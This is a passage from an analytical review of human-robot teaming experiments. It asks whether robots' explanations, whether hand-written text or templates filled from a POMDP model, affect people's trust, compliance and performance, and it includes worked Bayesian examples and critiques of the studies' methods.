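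People who heard the explanation tended to play better in the first two runs, but by the third there was no difference. This pattern was significant for both key presses and lost games, although no comparison within a single run was. Both groups reported the robot's errors quickly and accurately, so paying more attention to the game did no measurable harm. Trust ratings fell after errors but did not depend on the explanation.

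The explanation may even have made errors look worse. People who had heard it gave the robot higher malfunction ratings after an error than after a run without one. The ratings from people who had not heard it fell between those two. Telling people that a robot is designed to avoid something gives them a standard to judge it by.

### Reasons that raised trust

Prepared explanations did raise trust in two other experiments. *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether explanations work better when they suit the listener's role. Kap first used a questionnaire to find which explanation styles people ranked highest in the main situations of a rescue task. Then 46 people each led a simulated search-and-rescue team, in which the robot used either the styles that suited a team leader or styles picked at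 random.

People who received the matching styles trusted the robot more, felt that they understood it better and were more satisfied with its explanations. But they did not perform significantly better as a team or have better situation awareness. Both groups received explanations, so the thesis measured the effect of explanation style, not of explaining itself.

In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people in a virtual military mission learned how a robot was supposed to reach its goal and then saw it take a different path. The robot either explained the change or did not, and the result was either better or worse than the original plan would have achieved. Trust held steady when the robot gave an explanation and fell when it did not. Explanations did not increase workload.

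The outcome also affected trust, but explaining the detour helped about as much when it turned out badly as when it turned out well. As with the soldier detector, the explanation supported trust without helping people tell a good decision from a bad one. Continuing to trust the robot may still have been reasonable, since a sensible decision can turn out badly. The experiment could not show whether explanations affected the mission's success, because the researchers had fixed the outcome in advance.

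### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared its explanations with.

| Experiment | Compared with | Effect on trust | Effect on behaviour or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Shorter explanations | Small, and only for some of the robot's work | None on target detection |
| Chiou and colleagues | Status updates without reasons | None | None on victims located |
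| Nayyar and colleagues | A request without a reason | Compliance measured instead | Compliance rose from 22% to 44% |
| Rosenthal and Carter | Instructions without a reason | None on ratings | Better play at first |
| Kap | Styles picked at random | Higher | None on team performance |
| Kox and colleagues | A less transparent robot | Trust held steady instead of falling | Outcome fixed in advance |

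The results conflict most sharply on whether a robot protects people's trust by explaining why it left its planned route. Explaining protected trust in the experiment by Kox and colleagues, but it made no difference in the one by Chiou and colleagues. In the Kox experiment, the robot that explained itself also sent regular status updates, which may account for some of the benefit. In the Chiou experiment, even the robot that never explained sent updates, so the comparison better isolated the effect of giving reasons. The detours in that experiment also needed less explaining because people could see the obstacles on video.

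High workload is a less convincing reason for the explanations' failure to help. People in the Minecraft experiment rated their workload at 24.5 out of 30, and Chiou and colleagues suggest that participants had no time to reconsider their trust. But the second mission was harder than the first, and some of its victims would die unless the team reached them within ten minutes. If workload or time pressure had prevented the explanations from helping, the explanations should have helped more in the easier first mission. The effect of the conditions on the number of victims located did not differ significantly between missions (p = 0.90), although with 15 people per condition the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

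The evacuation experiment is also evidence that time pressure does not always stop explanations from working. Participants could see a countdown on the screen, but a few words from the robot still changed where many of them went. A short message may even be more persuasive in a hurry because people have no time to check it.

Whether the text tells people what to do seems to matter more. The guide robot's message named an action people could take immediately. In the Minecraft follow-up, the robot's answer often contained what people had to report. But people who learned why the squad robot had acted, or why the rescue robot had skipped a room, did not necessarily have to do anything differently.

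Instructions can't fully account for the results, though. All four of the guide robot's messages asked people to follow it, yet compliance ranged from 22% to 44%, so the reason had an effect beyond that of the request. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so a better test would give people the same reason with and without an instruction, in a task where following the robot is sometimes a mistake.

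### What a script or hidden operator conceals

In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person plays the part of a machine. This lets researchers test how people would respond to a robot that would be too expensive to build. A script also gives researchers control over the wording, which let Nayyar and colleagues change a single clause and observe the effect. They found that a reason with almost no content can increase compliance, and this finding does not depend on the robot being real.

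It is harder to draw conclusions about whether explanations help a team, because a scripted explanation always fits the situation. The person who writes it knows what will happen, which events will surprise the teammate and what caused them. A robot that generates its own explanations has only its sensors and calculations. If these produce a wrong decision, they are likely to produce a wrong explanation too.

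A rescue robot might take ten detours in a building, eight because rubble blocks the passage and two because its depth sensor misreads a cloud of dust as rubble. It would explain every detour by saying that the passage was blocked. A teammate who accepted all ten explanations would mark two open passages as closed, and rescuers might then avoid the quickest way to a victim. In the Minecraft experiment, the researcher knew the building, so all ten explanations would have been true and the teammate would have been right to accept them.

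If an explanation raises trust in a robot that never errs, we don't know whether it would also raise trust in one that often errs. A failure to improve performance is also weak evidence against explanations when the robot never errs. The rescue robot in the first Minecraft experiment made no bad decisions, so its explanations could not have helped people spot one.

A hidden operator also understands language better than many robots could. Participants in that experiment could type whatever they liked, and the researcher could recognise a loosely worded question such as "Why the deviation" and choose a fitting reply. But people follow rules less consistently than software does. The robot's rules were the same whether or not participants had trained to ask questions, yet it sent significantly more unprompted messages in teams with the training. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that this inconsistency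 was a confounding factor.

Researchers can script errors, as Wright and colleagues did, and mistaken explanations to go with them. But they then have to decide what the robot would have concluded from a bad sensor reading and how sure it would have been. If a dust cloud leaves the robot only 60% sure that a passage is blocked, a realistic explanation would have to include that doubt and the reason 60% was enough to justify a detour, given the time the robot would lose and the victims it might miss.

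## Why prepared text falls short when beliefs are uncertain and goals conflict

Many robots assign probabilities to what they cannot observe, then compare the likely gains and losses of each action. A robot might calculate, for example, whether a 60% chance of a blocked passage justifies a detour. Wang and colleagues argue that hand-crafted explanations "do not scale" to this kind of reasoning. They built a robot that generates its own explanations for this reason, but they don't work out the claim in detail, and no group in their experiments received fixed text. Their scout mission is simple enough that we can check the claim with arithmetic.

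### How the scout robot decides

At each of the eight buildings, the scout robot has to decide whether the danger justifies the minute it takes to use protective gear. Its sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, its camera and its microphone can all be wrong.

It makes this decision with a POMDP, which Wang and colleagues define by six parts, written ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, Ω, *O*, *R*⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the scout mission |
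|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world, including facts hidden from the robot | Where robot and teammate are, the teammate's health, the time used so far, and which buildings hold gunmen or chemicals |
| *A* | The actions open to the robot | Moving to another point in the town, or declaring a building safe or dangerous |
| *P* | The probability that an action leads from one state to another | Moves always succeed. Declaring a dangerous building safe will probably lead to injury, but the teammate may ignore the advice |
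| Ω | The observations the robot can receive | For example, "gunman detected" or "no gunman detected" |
| *O* | The probability of each observation in each state | For example, a 30% chance that the camera misses a gunman who is there |
| *R* | The reward function, which gives each state a numerical value | Higher when the teammate has searched every building and is healthy, lower as time passes |

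The robot can't observe directly whether a building is dangerous. It works instead with a belief *b*, which assigns a probability *b*(*s*) to every possible state *s*. After taking action *a* and receiving observation ω, it computes a new probability for each state *s*′:

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, ω) Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / Pr(ω | *b*, *a*).

The sum gives the probability of *s*′ before the robot takes the observation into account. Each earlier state *s* contributes its probability multiplied by the chance that action *a* turned it into *s*′. *O*(*s*′, *a*, ω) is the chance of receiving ω if *s*′ is the true state, so states that make the observation likely gain probability and the others lose it. The denominator is the overall chance of receiving ω, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the world doesn't change during the scan, the formula reduces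 to Bayes' rule.

The robot then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Looking one step ahead, the expected reward of action *a* is

Σₛ *b*(*s*) Σₛ′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *R*(*s*′),

which is the value of every possible result multiplied by its probability. The scout robot looks a limited number of steps ahead by simulating what might follow each action. It does this only for the belief it has at that moment, and does not work out in advance what to do under every belief it might come to have. When the mission starts, there is therefore no finished list of decisions to which a writer could attach explanations.

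Robots have successfully reasoned this way in navigation, search, autonomous driving and handling objects, according to *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022). Engineers once considered the method too slow for robots. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) credits approximate solvers, which sample possible futures, with making it practical. These solvers find good plans but not optimal ones, so a robot that uses one can truthfully report that an action came out best in its calculation, but not that it was the best action possible.

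The hidden facts can also concern the teammate. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, and each has a private view of what the result should look like. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the person's target from what the person does and says. To explain its next move, such a robot might have to say what it thinks the person wants.

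### The same camera report with different levels of danger

Suppose that gunmen are the only possible danger in a building, and that the figures are as follows (all of them invented).

| | If gunmen are inside | If the building is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the scan | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the camera detects nobody | 30% | 100% |
| Chance that the microphone picks up friendly talk | 20% | 90% |
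| Chance that it picks up suspicious talk | 80% | 10% |

Suppose also that the errors of camera and microphone are unrelated. If the camera detects nobody and the talk is friendly, the probability of danger is

(0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.9) = 0.018 / 0.648 ≈ 2.8%.

If the camera detects nobody and the talk is suspicious, it is

(0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.072 / 0.142 ≈ 51%.

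The hand-written warning about the camera would be the same at both buildings, although the chance of danger is 1 in 36 at one and slightly more than 1 in 2 at the other.

Putting the miss rate into the warning wouldn't solve this, because the miss rate is the chance that the camera detects nobody when a gunman is there. The teammate needs the chance that a gunman is there when the camera has detected nobody. With these figures, that chance is 11% from the camera alone, and 2.8% or 51% once the microphone's reading is included. A teammate who learns that the camera misses 30% of gunmen may conclude that it is 30%.

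### How the goals change the advice

A probability of danger does not yet tell the teammate whether to wear the gear. Suppose that the gear costs 60 seconds and protects fully, and that an injury costs the team *C* seconds. Going in without gear then costs *pC* seconds on average, where *p* is the probability of danger. The robot should advise gear when *pC* is more than 60, or

*p* > 60 / *C*.

If an injury counts as a loss of 600 seconds, the same as the ten-minute restart considered earlier, the threshold is again 10%. At the building with friendly talk, the average loss from going in unprotected is about 17 seconds, so the robot should declare it safe. If an injury counts as a loss of 6,000 seconds, the threshold falls to 1%. With the same sensor readings and belief, the average loss at that building is 167 seconds, so the robot should advise gear.

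The reward function in the robot's POMDP includes these penalties as weights on the robot's goals. Wang and colleagues note that a robot with a low weight on its teammate's health may let them search potentially dangerous buildings to finish sooner. A robot with a low weight on time may scan a building repeatedly until it is almost certain. They treat the weights as a measure of how benevolent the robot is towards its teammate.

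Someone who doesn't know the weights can easily misread the advice. A teammate who hears friendly talk and learns that the camera detected nobody, but is still advised to wear gear, may suspect a broken sensor, when the real reason might be that the designers weighted injury very heavily. An explanation that covers only the sensors would lead this teammate to look for a fault that isn't there.

The choice between counting an injury as 600 or 6,000 seconds changes the robot's advice only for buildings with a danger between 1% and 10%. At 51%, for example, the robot should advise gear either way. A sentence about goals would therefore be unnecessary for buildings outside that range, but essential for some of the buildings that look safest.

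### Counting the messages

To write a complete message for every situation, designers would have to cover each combination of sensor readings, recommendation, confidence and effects on goals. The table shows the number of combinations for a robot with three sensors that each give one of two readings. The robot reports its confidence as a whole number from 0% to 100% and describes the effect on each of two goals as good or bad.

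| Element of the message | Possible values | Reusable parts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons sensor | 2 | 2 |
| Camera | 2 | 2 |
| Microphone | 2 | 2 |
| Recommendation | 2 | 2 |
| Confidence | 101 | 1 (a sentence with a gap for the number) |
| Effect on the teammate's health | 2 | 2 |
| Effect on time | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6,464 (values multiplied) | 13 (parts added) |

A fourth sensor doubles the number of whole messages to 12,928 but adds only two parts, for a total of 15. In general, *n* such sensors allow 808 × 2ⁿ messages and require 2*n* + 7 parts. Ten sensors therefore allow 827,392 messages and require 27 parts.

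The number of whole messages is an upper limit, and the scout mission described here needs far fewer. If every building starts with the same probability of danger and the weights never change, the three readings determine the belief, which determines the recommendation. There are only eight combinations of readings, so eight messages would be enough, and a designer could write them in an afternoon.

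The number grows when the robot's circumstances vary. Early reports about the town may give each building a different starting probability. A robot that scans repeatedly also has a history of readings to explain. Ten scans with three sensors can produce 11³ = 1,331 different tallies, even if only the number of times each reading occurred matters. If people come and go between scans, the order matters too, and there are 8¹⁰, or more than a billion, possible sequences. Some POMDPs have millions of states, as Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) note in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*.

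People also ask different questions about the same decision. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) wrote that programmers who use canned text (text stored in advance for a program to display) have to anticipate every question, which is nearly impossible for large systems. Swartout had seen how varied the questions could be in informal trials in 1979, when medical students and fellows tried a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. One asked how the program had calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, another asked why it recommended a temporary reduction, and a third was unsure whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but steady. Messages written for every result of a calculation may still not answer any of these questions.

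### What the reusable parts leave out

Reusable parts avoid the multiplication, and the robot can always assemble a true message from them. At the building with suspicious talk, it might report that its weapons sensor detected nothing, its camera detected nobody and its microphone picked up a suspicious conversation. It would add that it is 51% confident the building is dangerous, that going in without gear could be harmful and that the gear would slow the teammate down.

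Two of the three readings in this message suggest that the building is safe, so a teammate who just counts them might go in unprotected. To see why the robot reaches a different conclusion, the teammate has to know how strong the evidence from each reading is. We can work this out from the odds of danger, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. They start at 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. The camera detects nobody in 30% of dangerous buildings and all safe ones, so that reading divides the odds by about 3.3. Suspicious talk multiplies them by 8, which outweighs the camera's reading and brings the odds to about 1.03.

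At the safer building, friendly talk divides the odds by 4.5 and the camera's reading divides them by 3.3, so the robot should give the camera almost as much credit as the microphone. A writer who knew that the camera misses three gunmen in ten might reasonably but wrongly guess that its reading counted for little.

A template such as "the [first reading] outweighed the [second reading]" is easy to write, but choosing what goes into the gaps requires a calculation like the one above for every building. Swartout made a related complaint about canned text: the program has no concept of what the text means. It therefore cannot use the text itself to work out which reason matters most.

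The parts about goals have the same weakness. Going in without gear is labeled bad for the teammate's expected health and good for time, whether an injury counts as a loss of 600 seconds or 6,000. The robot would use the same two sentences in either case, even though its advice at the safer building would differ. The decision depends on the size of each effect, and the labels give only the direction.

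An example from Kraske and colleagues shows what a proper statement of a trade-off needs. In their simulation, a robot searches a grid for a hidden target and earns 500 points for finding it, plus 3 points for visiting a place of interest. They compare the robot's plan with a path that a user might propose. For each plan, they calculate how often it can expect to achieve each goal, counting later successes for less. Multiplying these frequencies by the points gives the value of the plan:

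- Robot's plan: 500 × 0.731 + 3 × 0.036 ≈ 366
- User's path: 500 × 0.296 + 3 × 0.684 ≈ 150

The user's path reaches the place of interest far more often, but the robot's plan finds the target more than twice as often, and the target is worth much more. An explanation that left out either the frequencies or the points would not explain the choice. In the run that Kraske and colleagues show, the user's path would have scored higher, 334 points to 270, because of where the target happened to be. A user who judged by that result would think the robot had chosen badly. An explanation would therefore also have to make clear that the robot had to decide before anyone knew where the target was.

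Including everything also fails, because the explanation then takes too long to read or hear. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) compares full narratives, built from a robot's structured store of knowledge, with shorter versions that a language model writes from them. At the two more detailed levels, the full narratives would take three and seven minutes to read silently, and the shorter versions 25 and 32 seconds. Even 25 seconds is long for a teammate who could put on the protective gear in about the same time, 30 seconds.

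### When a few broad cases are enough

The best reply to this is that the scout's teammate doesn't need to follow the calculation, only to choose whether to wear the gear. If an injury counts as 600 seconds lost, the figures above lead to a rule that designers could write before the mission: go in without gear only if the camera detects nobody and the talk is friendly.

With the same sensors, this rule gives the right choice whenever the probability of danger before the scan is between 4.4% and 62.5%. If that probability stays at 30%, the rule is right for any injury penalty between about 2 and 36 minutes. Above 36 minutes, the teammate should wear the gear everywhere, which is an even simpler rule. The designers therefore don't need precise figures, and the teammate doesn't need to hear about odds or weights.

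Wang and colleagues suggest that people could learn such rules for themselves. One of their examples is to be cautious when the camera reports no danger but the microphone picks up unfriendly conversation, which is nearly the same rule. Another is to disregard the robot when its confidence is below some threshold, such as 75%. That threshold would be too low if an injury meant losing 600 seconds. At 80% confidence that a building is safe, a teammate who trusted the robot would save 60 seconds but lose an average of 120 to injury, so the threshold should be at least 90%.

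Research on other machines gives the reply some support. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) concludes from a study that home robots should explain themselves in unexpected situations by mentioning the main beliefs and intentions behind the action. If few situations surprise people, the robot needs few explanations. But surprise depends on the listener, since a person who ordered the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is going there, while somebody else in the house may not. So the designers would have to predict who will be watching as well as what the robot will do.

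In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a software agent told its human partner which subtask it had chosen. These brief messages helped people adapt to the agent faster, particularly when spoken. People also wanted the agent to commit to plans beyond the next subtask, and they wanted to be able to tell it things in return. The agent had no model of its partner's intentions, so even a complete explanation of its reasoning could not have included how it would respond to those intentions.

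Another way to convey broad cases is to show them. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) proposes that people watch a small set of an agent's recorded runs beforehand to learn when to take over from it. The set must still include the situations in which taking over helps. The paper proposes using an algorithm to choose the runs, which suggests that even a few broad cases can be hard to choose by hand when an agent's behaviour is complicated.

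For the scout mission, the reply succeeds only if the teammate knows what the sensors picked up. A teammate who hears only that the cafe is safe can't use a rule about friendly talk. The rule can be fixed text, but the robot still has to report the readings at each building, which takes two short sentences chosen from four.

If the robot's model is wrong, prepared text can do better than an explanation computed from it. Suppose the camera still misses 30% of gunmen, but the designers entered a miss rate of 2%. At the building with suspicious talk, the robot would calculate about a 6% chance of danger and declare the building safe with 94% confidence. The true chance of danger is 51%. Any explanation computed from the model would contain the same mistake, and the precise number might make it more convincing. A teammate who had learned the rule about the microphone from the prepared text would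 put on the gear.

People can also supply reasons that the model doesn't contain. The robot's reward function may set the penalty for an injury at 6,000 seconds, but it doesn't record why the designers chose that figure. Swartout found this gap in the digitalis program, which could describe how it reduced a dose but not why the reduction made medical sense. The programmers had used that knowledge to write the program, which didn't need it to run. Swartout compares this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. People can write this kind of explanation in advance, because a sentence about why the team puts safety before speed may be true at every building.

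A person's explanation may also be easier to understand. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) warns that an explanation based on a robot's internal model may be of little use to a non-expert who pictures the task differently. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study that uses a human expert's explanations as the upper limit of quality and template text as the lower limit. The design assumes that an expert who can examine a decision will explain it well. The scout's teammate has no such expert to ask in the half-minute before entering a building, so they depend on text that someone wrote earlier without knowing the case.

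### Text that goes out of date

A good rule can become a bad one when the robot changes. Suppose engineers improve the camera so that it misses only 2% of gunmen. The danger at the building with suspicious talk is then about 6%, and if an injury counts as a loss of 600 seconds, the teammate should go in without gear. Under the old rule, they would still put it on. They would lose about 20 seconds on average at each such building, without anyone noticing the mistake.

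Programmers recognised this problem long before robots worked in teams. Swartout noted that people can change a program and its canned text independently, which makes it hard to keep the two consistent. Moore and Paris (1991) concluded in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* that a system has to build its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. They rejected both templates and canned text because nobody can guarantee that text written in advance will stay accurate as a system changes.

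Their objection is weaker for templates whose gaps the robot fills from its current model. When engineers update the camera's miss rate in the model, the number in the sentence changes too, but the wording around it stays the same. If the engineers add a heat sensor, the robot will use it immediately but cannot mention it until someone writes sentences about it. If they add a third goal, such as saving battery power, explanations that cover only safety and time will leave out a reason for the robot's choices.

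Prepared explanations are harder to keep accurate when a robot learns, because it can change without anyone deciding to change it. Wang and colleagues observe that learning can improve a robot's decisions while making them less predictable. An engineer who replaces a camera knows which explanations to check, but after a robot has adjusted hundreds of probabilities during a mission, its designers may not know which explanations are still true.

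The mission can also change while the robot stays the same. In the original mission, the safest response to a warning about the camera is to wear the gear at every building, which wastes some time but protects the team from having to start again. In the version Wang and colleagues used in 2018, the team had to search 15 buildings in ten minutes, the gear took 40 seconds to put on and take off, and an injury lost the team three minutes. Wearing the gear at every building would use up practically all of the ten minutes, so a team that responded to the warning this way would fail, even though the warning would still be true.

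The rule about the microphone would still hold after this change. The gear is now worthwhile when the danger exceeds 40 / 180, or 22%, which is still between 2.8% and 51%. Prepared text can remain correct after some changes if it names a condition that separates the dangerous buildings from the safe ones, but the warning about the camera names no such condition.

Even this rule does not account for the deadline, because a threshold of 22% gives every second the same value. A 40-second delay matters little to a team that is well ahead, but it may cause a team with three buildings left and a minute to go to miss the deadline. The state in a POMDP can include the time used so far, so the robot may give different advice at two buildings with identical readings. Text written in advance would need to cover the remaining time and buildings as well as the readings. Wang and colleagues instead kept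 the human-written sentences and had the robot fill them in from its POMDP. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes this method among those that explain individual actions.

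## Experiments with templates filled in from the robot's own model

The scout robot runs on PsychSim, a program for simulating agents that hold beliefs and pursue goals. Developers can inspect each step of an agent's calculation, so they can also use the numbers behind the robot's decision to call a building safe in a sentence about that decision. Wang and colleagues wrote one kind of template for each of the six parts of the POMDP.

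### Six templates and what people still write

| Part of the model | Example | What the robot works out |
|---|---|---|
| Action (*A*) | "I think the doctor's office is safe." | Which action has the highest expected reward |
| State (*S*) | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." | *b*(safe), the probability it assigns to the building being safe |
| Outcome (*P*) | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" without gear | Σₛ *b*(*s*) × Pr(injury in state *s* without gear) |
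| Observation (Ω) | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." | Which reading it received |
| Sensor accuracy (*O*) | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." | How often the camera reports no gunman when gunmen are there |
| Reward (*R*) | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." | Whether the expected reward for each goal is positive or negative |

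Only the templates for state, outcome and sensor accuracy contain a number. In the other three, the calculation just selects a ready-made sentence.

To fill in the sensor-accuracy template, the robot takes all states in which gunmen are at its location, adds up the probabilities of every reading other than "gunman detected", and divides by the total for all readings. This gives each state equal weight, whatever the robot currently believes. Suppose a model had one state for daylight and one for darkness, and the camera missed 10% of gunmen in daylight and 50% in the dark. The robot would then report a 30% miss rate at both noon and midnight. The outcome template does reflect the current situation, because the robot multiplies the chance of injury in each state by its belief in that state.

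People still write most of the text. They write a string for every action and every possible reading, and two sentences for each goal, one for a positive expected reward and one for a negative one. They also write the words around each number and specify which belief it comes from. Wang and colleagues say that the formats can be used for any POMDP. The calculations can, but a hospital that used the method for a delivery robot would need somebody to write new sentences about wards, lifts and medicines.

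The researchers also chose which templates the robot used. They gave each group of participants one kind of explanation, which the robot repeated at every building. None of their experiments tested the templates for outcomes or sensor accuracy.

### Percentages or words

Before settling on "67% confident", Wang and colleagues looked at research on how people understand risk. A 2009 review by Visschers and colleagues found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers, for their accuracy, but use words when telling others about them. This led to a recommendation that any message about the uncertainty behind a decision include a number.

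Waters and colleagues found in 2006 that people weighing medical trade-offs did better with percentages, such as 67%, than with frequencies, such as 2 out of 3. But participants said they preferred words to numbers. In a 1989 study by Hendrickx and colleagues, people gave numbers less weight when they also received more anecdotal evidence. This could be a problem for a robot that combines templates, because a teammate who reads that the microphone picked up a friendly conversation may pay less attention to the percentage that follows.

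Wang and colleagues concluded that both forms are useful and that it was unclear which suits human-robot teams better. Their experiments don't answer this question. Some participants received a percentage and others received sensor readings in words, but nobody received the robot's uncertainty in words, such as "fairly confident", or both a percentage and sensor readings.

### The 2016 experiment

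Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant completed three missions with the same version of the simulated robot and filled in a questionnaire after each one. Half of them worked with a robot that was always right, and the rest worked with the version whose camera misses gunmen. That version was wrong in about one in six of its calls, but it never called a safe building dangerous.

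The researchers compared four kinds of message:

- **No explanation.** The robot gave only its verdict.
- **Two sensor readings.** It also reported what its weapons sensor and camera had found, and used the reward templates to mention the danger and the delay from wearing gear.
- **Three sensor readings.** It added the microphone's reading and dropped the sentences about danger and delay.
- **Confidence figure.** It gave its verdict and a percentage, such as 78%, but no readings.

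These are the results for the robot with the faulty camera:

| | No explanation | Two readings | Three readings | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Recommendations followed | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |

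Explanations that gave three readings and those that gave the confidence figure each did significantly better than both no explanation and explanations that gave two readings, on every measure except compliance. No difference in compliance was significant. The three-reading and confidence explanations did not differ significantly from each other on any measure.

Compliance hides an important change, because following a right call and following a wrong one both count towards it. The published averages allow us to estimate the two separately. Let *w* be the share of the robot's calls that are wrong, *x* the share of wrong calls that people follow and *y* the share of right calls that they follow. Then

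recommendations followed = *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*

correct decisions = *w*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *w*)*y*.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *w*(2*x* − 1), which gives *x* and then *y*. With *w* at one in six, the estimates are:

| | No explanation | Two readings | Three readings | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls followed | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |
| Right calls followed | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |

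People who received useful explanations followed the robot more when it was right and less when it was wrong, so misuse and disuse both fell while overall compliance hardly changed. The estimates assume that the robot gave every group the same share of wrong calls, though restarts after a death may have changed that share slightly. The research group's later papers report an error rate of 20% for the robot, but using that figure changes each estimate by at most four points.

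This is a better result than in the soldier-detection studies, where giving people an explanation beforehand made them rely more on both good and bad detectors.

With the perfect robot, no type of explanation significantly affected any measure. Wang and colleagues suggest that these participants never had to question the robot and so may not have studied its explanations. Compliance and trust also had little room to improve, since people who received no explanation already followed 93% of the robot's calls and rated their trust at 6.39 out of 7. But they completed only 77% of their missions, compared with 92% for people who received three readings and 95% for those who received the confidence figure. Each of these groups had between 18 and 31 people, which may have been too few to detect a real benefit.

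### Why two sensor readings did not help

When the robot with the faulty camera called a building safe, its weapons sensor had found no chemicals and its camera had found no gunmen. The two-reading message was therefore the same whether the building was safe or held gunmen the camera had missed. All of the robot's errors were false "safe" calls, so the readings could not help anyone tell them from correct ones.

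The microphone still worked, so both its reading and the confidence figure differed between these buildings.

The researchers also removed the sentences about danger and delay before testing the third reading, so the messages with two and three readings differed in length as well as content. Length is unlikely to explain the results, because the robot that gave no explanation sent the shortest messages and its teammates did poorly. The two successful messages both changed when a "safe" call was likely to be wrong.

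Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations made much difference only when they helped people decide what to do. On this account, people don't trust a robot more just because it explains itself. Explanations that gave two readings made people feel they understood the robot better but didn't increase their trust in it.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The researchers added the two successful conditions in a second round, after a preliminary analysis of the first. Everyone who received no explanation took part in the first round. The large difference in success is therefore between people recruited at different times, and the second group may have been better at the task for reasons unrelated to explanations.

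Results for the perfect robot offer a rough check. In the first round, groups with this robot completed 77% of their missions without an explanation and, judging from the published averages, about 76% with two readings. In the second round, its groups completed 92% and 95%. Even if this whole difference came from better participants, subtracting it from the results for the faulty robot would still leave the useful explanations about 27 percentage points ahead of no explanation. Second-round participants also made no more correct decisions with the perfect robot than first-round participants who had received no explanation, which counts against the idea that they were generally more careful.

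The researchers excluded 18 people, all of them in conditions with explanations, because of incomplete entries such as skipped questions or abandoned missions. If people who were doing badly gave up, the published success rates would be too high.

If everyone missing had failed all three missions, the completion rates with the faulty robot would have been 79% for the group that received three readings and 89% for the group that received the confidence figure. The researchers assigned 25 people to each second-round condition, so each full group would have attempted 75 missions. The 21 people who remained in the three-readings group completed 59, and the 23 who remained in the confidence-figure group completed 67.

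Wang and colleagues' other 2016 paper lists smaller groups, which would lower these figures to about 68% and 74%. But groups of those sizes could not have produced the published success rates, and the two rows of the table that lists them appear to be swapped. Either way, the success rate is well above the 52% achieved without an explanation.

Explanations may not have caused the missing data. The group sizes suggest that every loss occurred in the second round, when all participants received an explanation. The first-round groups that received two readings seem to have lost nobody.

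This experiment is also easy to count more than once. The two 2016 papers report the same participants, except that one leaves out those who received two readings. The 2015 paper by Wang and colleagues seems to be a preliminary report on the first round, since its four groups match that round's in size, although some of its averages differ.

The experiment also can't show that templates work better than fixed text, because no group received a hand-written explanation. A fair test would give everyone the same three readings and give half the participants a prepared rule as well, such as wearing the gear whenever the microphone picks up suspicious talk. The 2016 participants had to work out that rule themselves, and about a third of the wrong calls still misled them. Stating the rule in a sentence might have helped them more than the template did.

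### Why people trusted the faulty robot more

When the messages included a confidence figure, people trusted the faulty robot about as much as the perfect one (6.15 compared with 6.18). This looks like the undeserved trust that people placed in the soldier detector. But Wang and colleagues argue that a robot whose messages help people catch its errors may deserve more trust, because it is more useful than one that makes the same errors without warning.

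Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (2017), looked for evidence of this among the 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. They compared people's trust after each mission with how often they had followed the robot and how often they had decided correctly. By the third mission, trust correlated at 0.54 with correct decisions but only 0.28 with following the robot. People who ignored a wrong call and then followed the next correct one trusted the robot most. Those who followed both calls trusted it no more than those who ignored both.

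The analysis fits the idea that people trust a robot when they can tell whether it is right. But it pooled all four kinds of message, and the groups that received useful explanations both trusted the robot more and made better decisions. Trust and correct decisions would therefore be correlated even if they were unrelated within each group.

A later analysis, *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), accounted for which robot and explanation each person had received and how often the person followed the robot. People who made more correct decisions still rated the same robot higher on benevolence and integrity. Each additional ten percentage points of correct decisions went with a benevolence rating about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale. The result for ability was not significant, but only 78 people had answered all of those questions.

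Gurney and colleagues interpret this as a bias. The robot's sensor readings followed a script, so people with the same version of the robot received the same advice, and differences in their results came from their own choices. People seem to have given the robot some of the credit for those choices. It could also be that people who liked the robot read its messages more carefully and did better as a result. In either case, a rise in trust after a successful mission is weak evidence that people have judged the robot accurately.

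### An experiment with cadets

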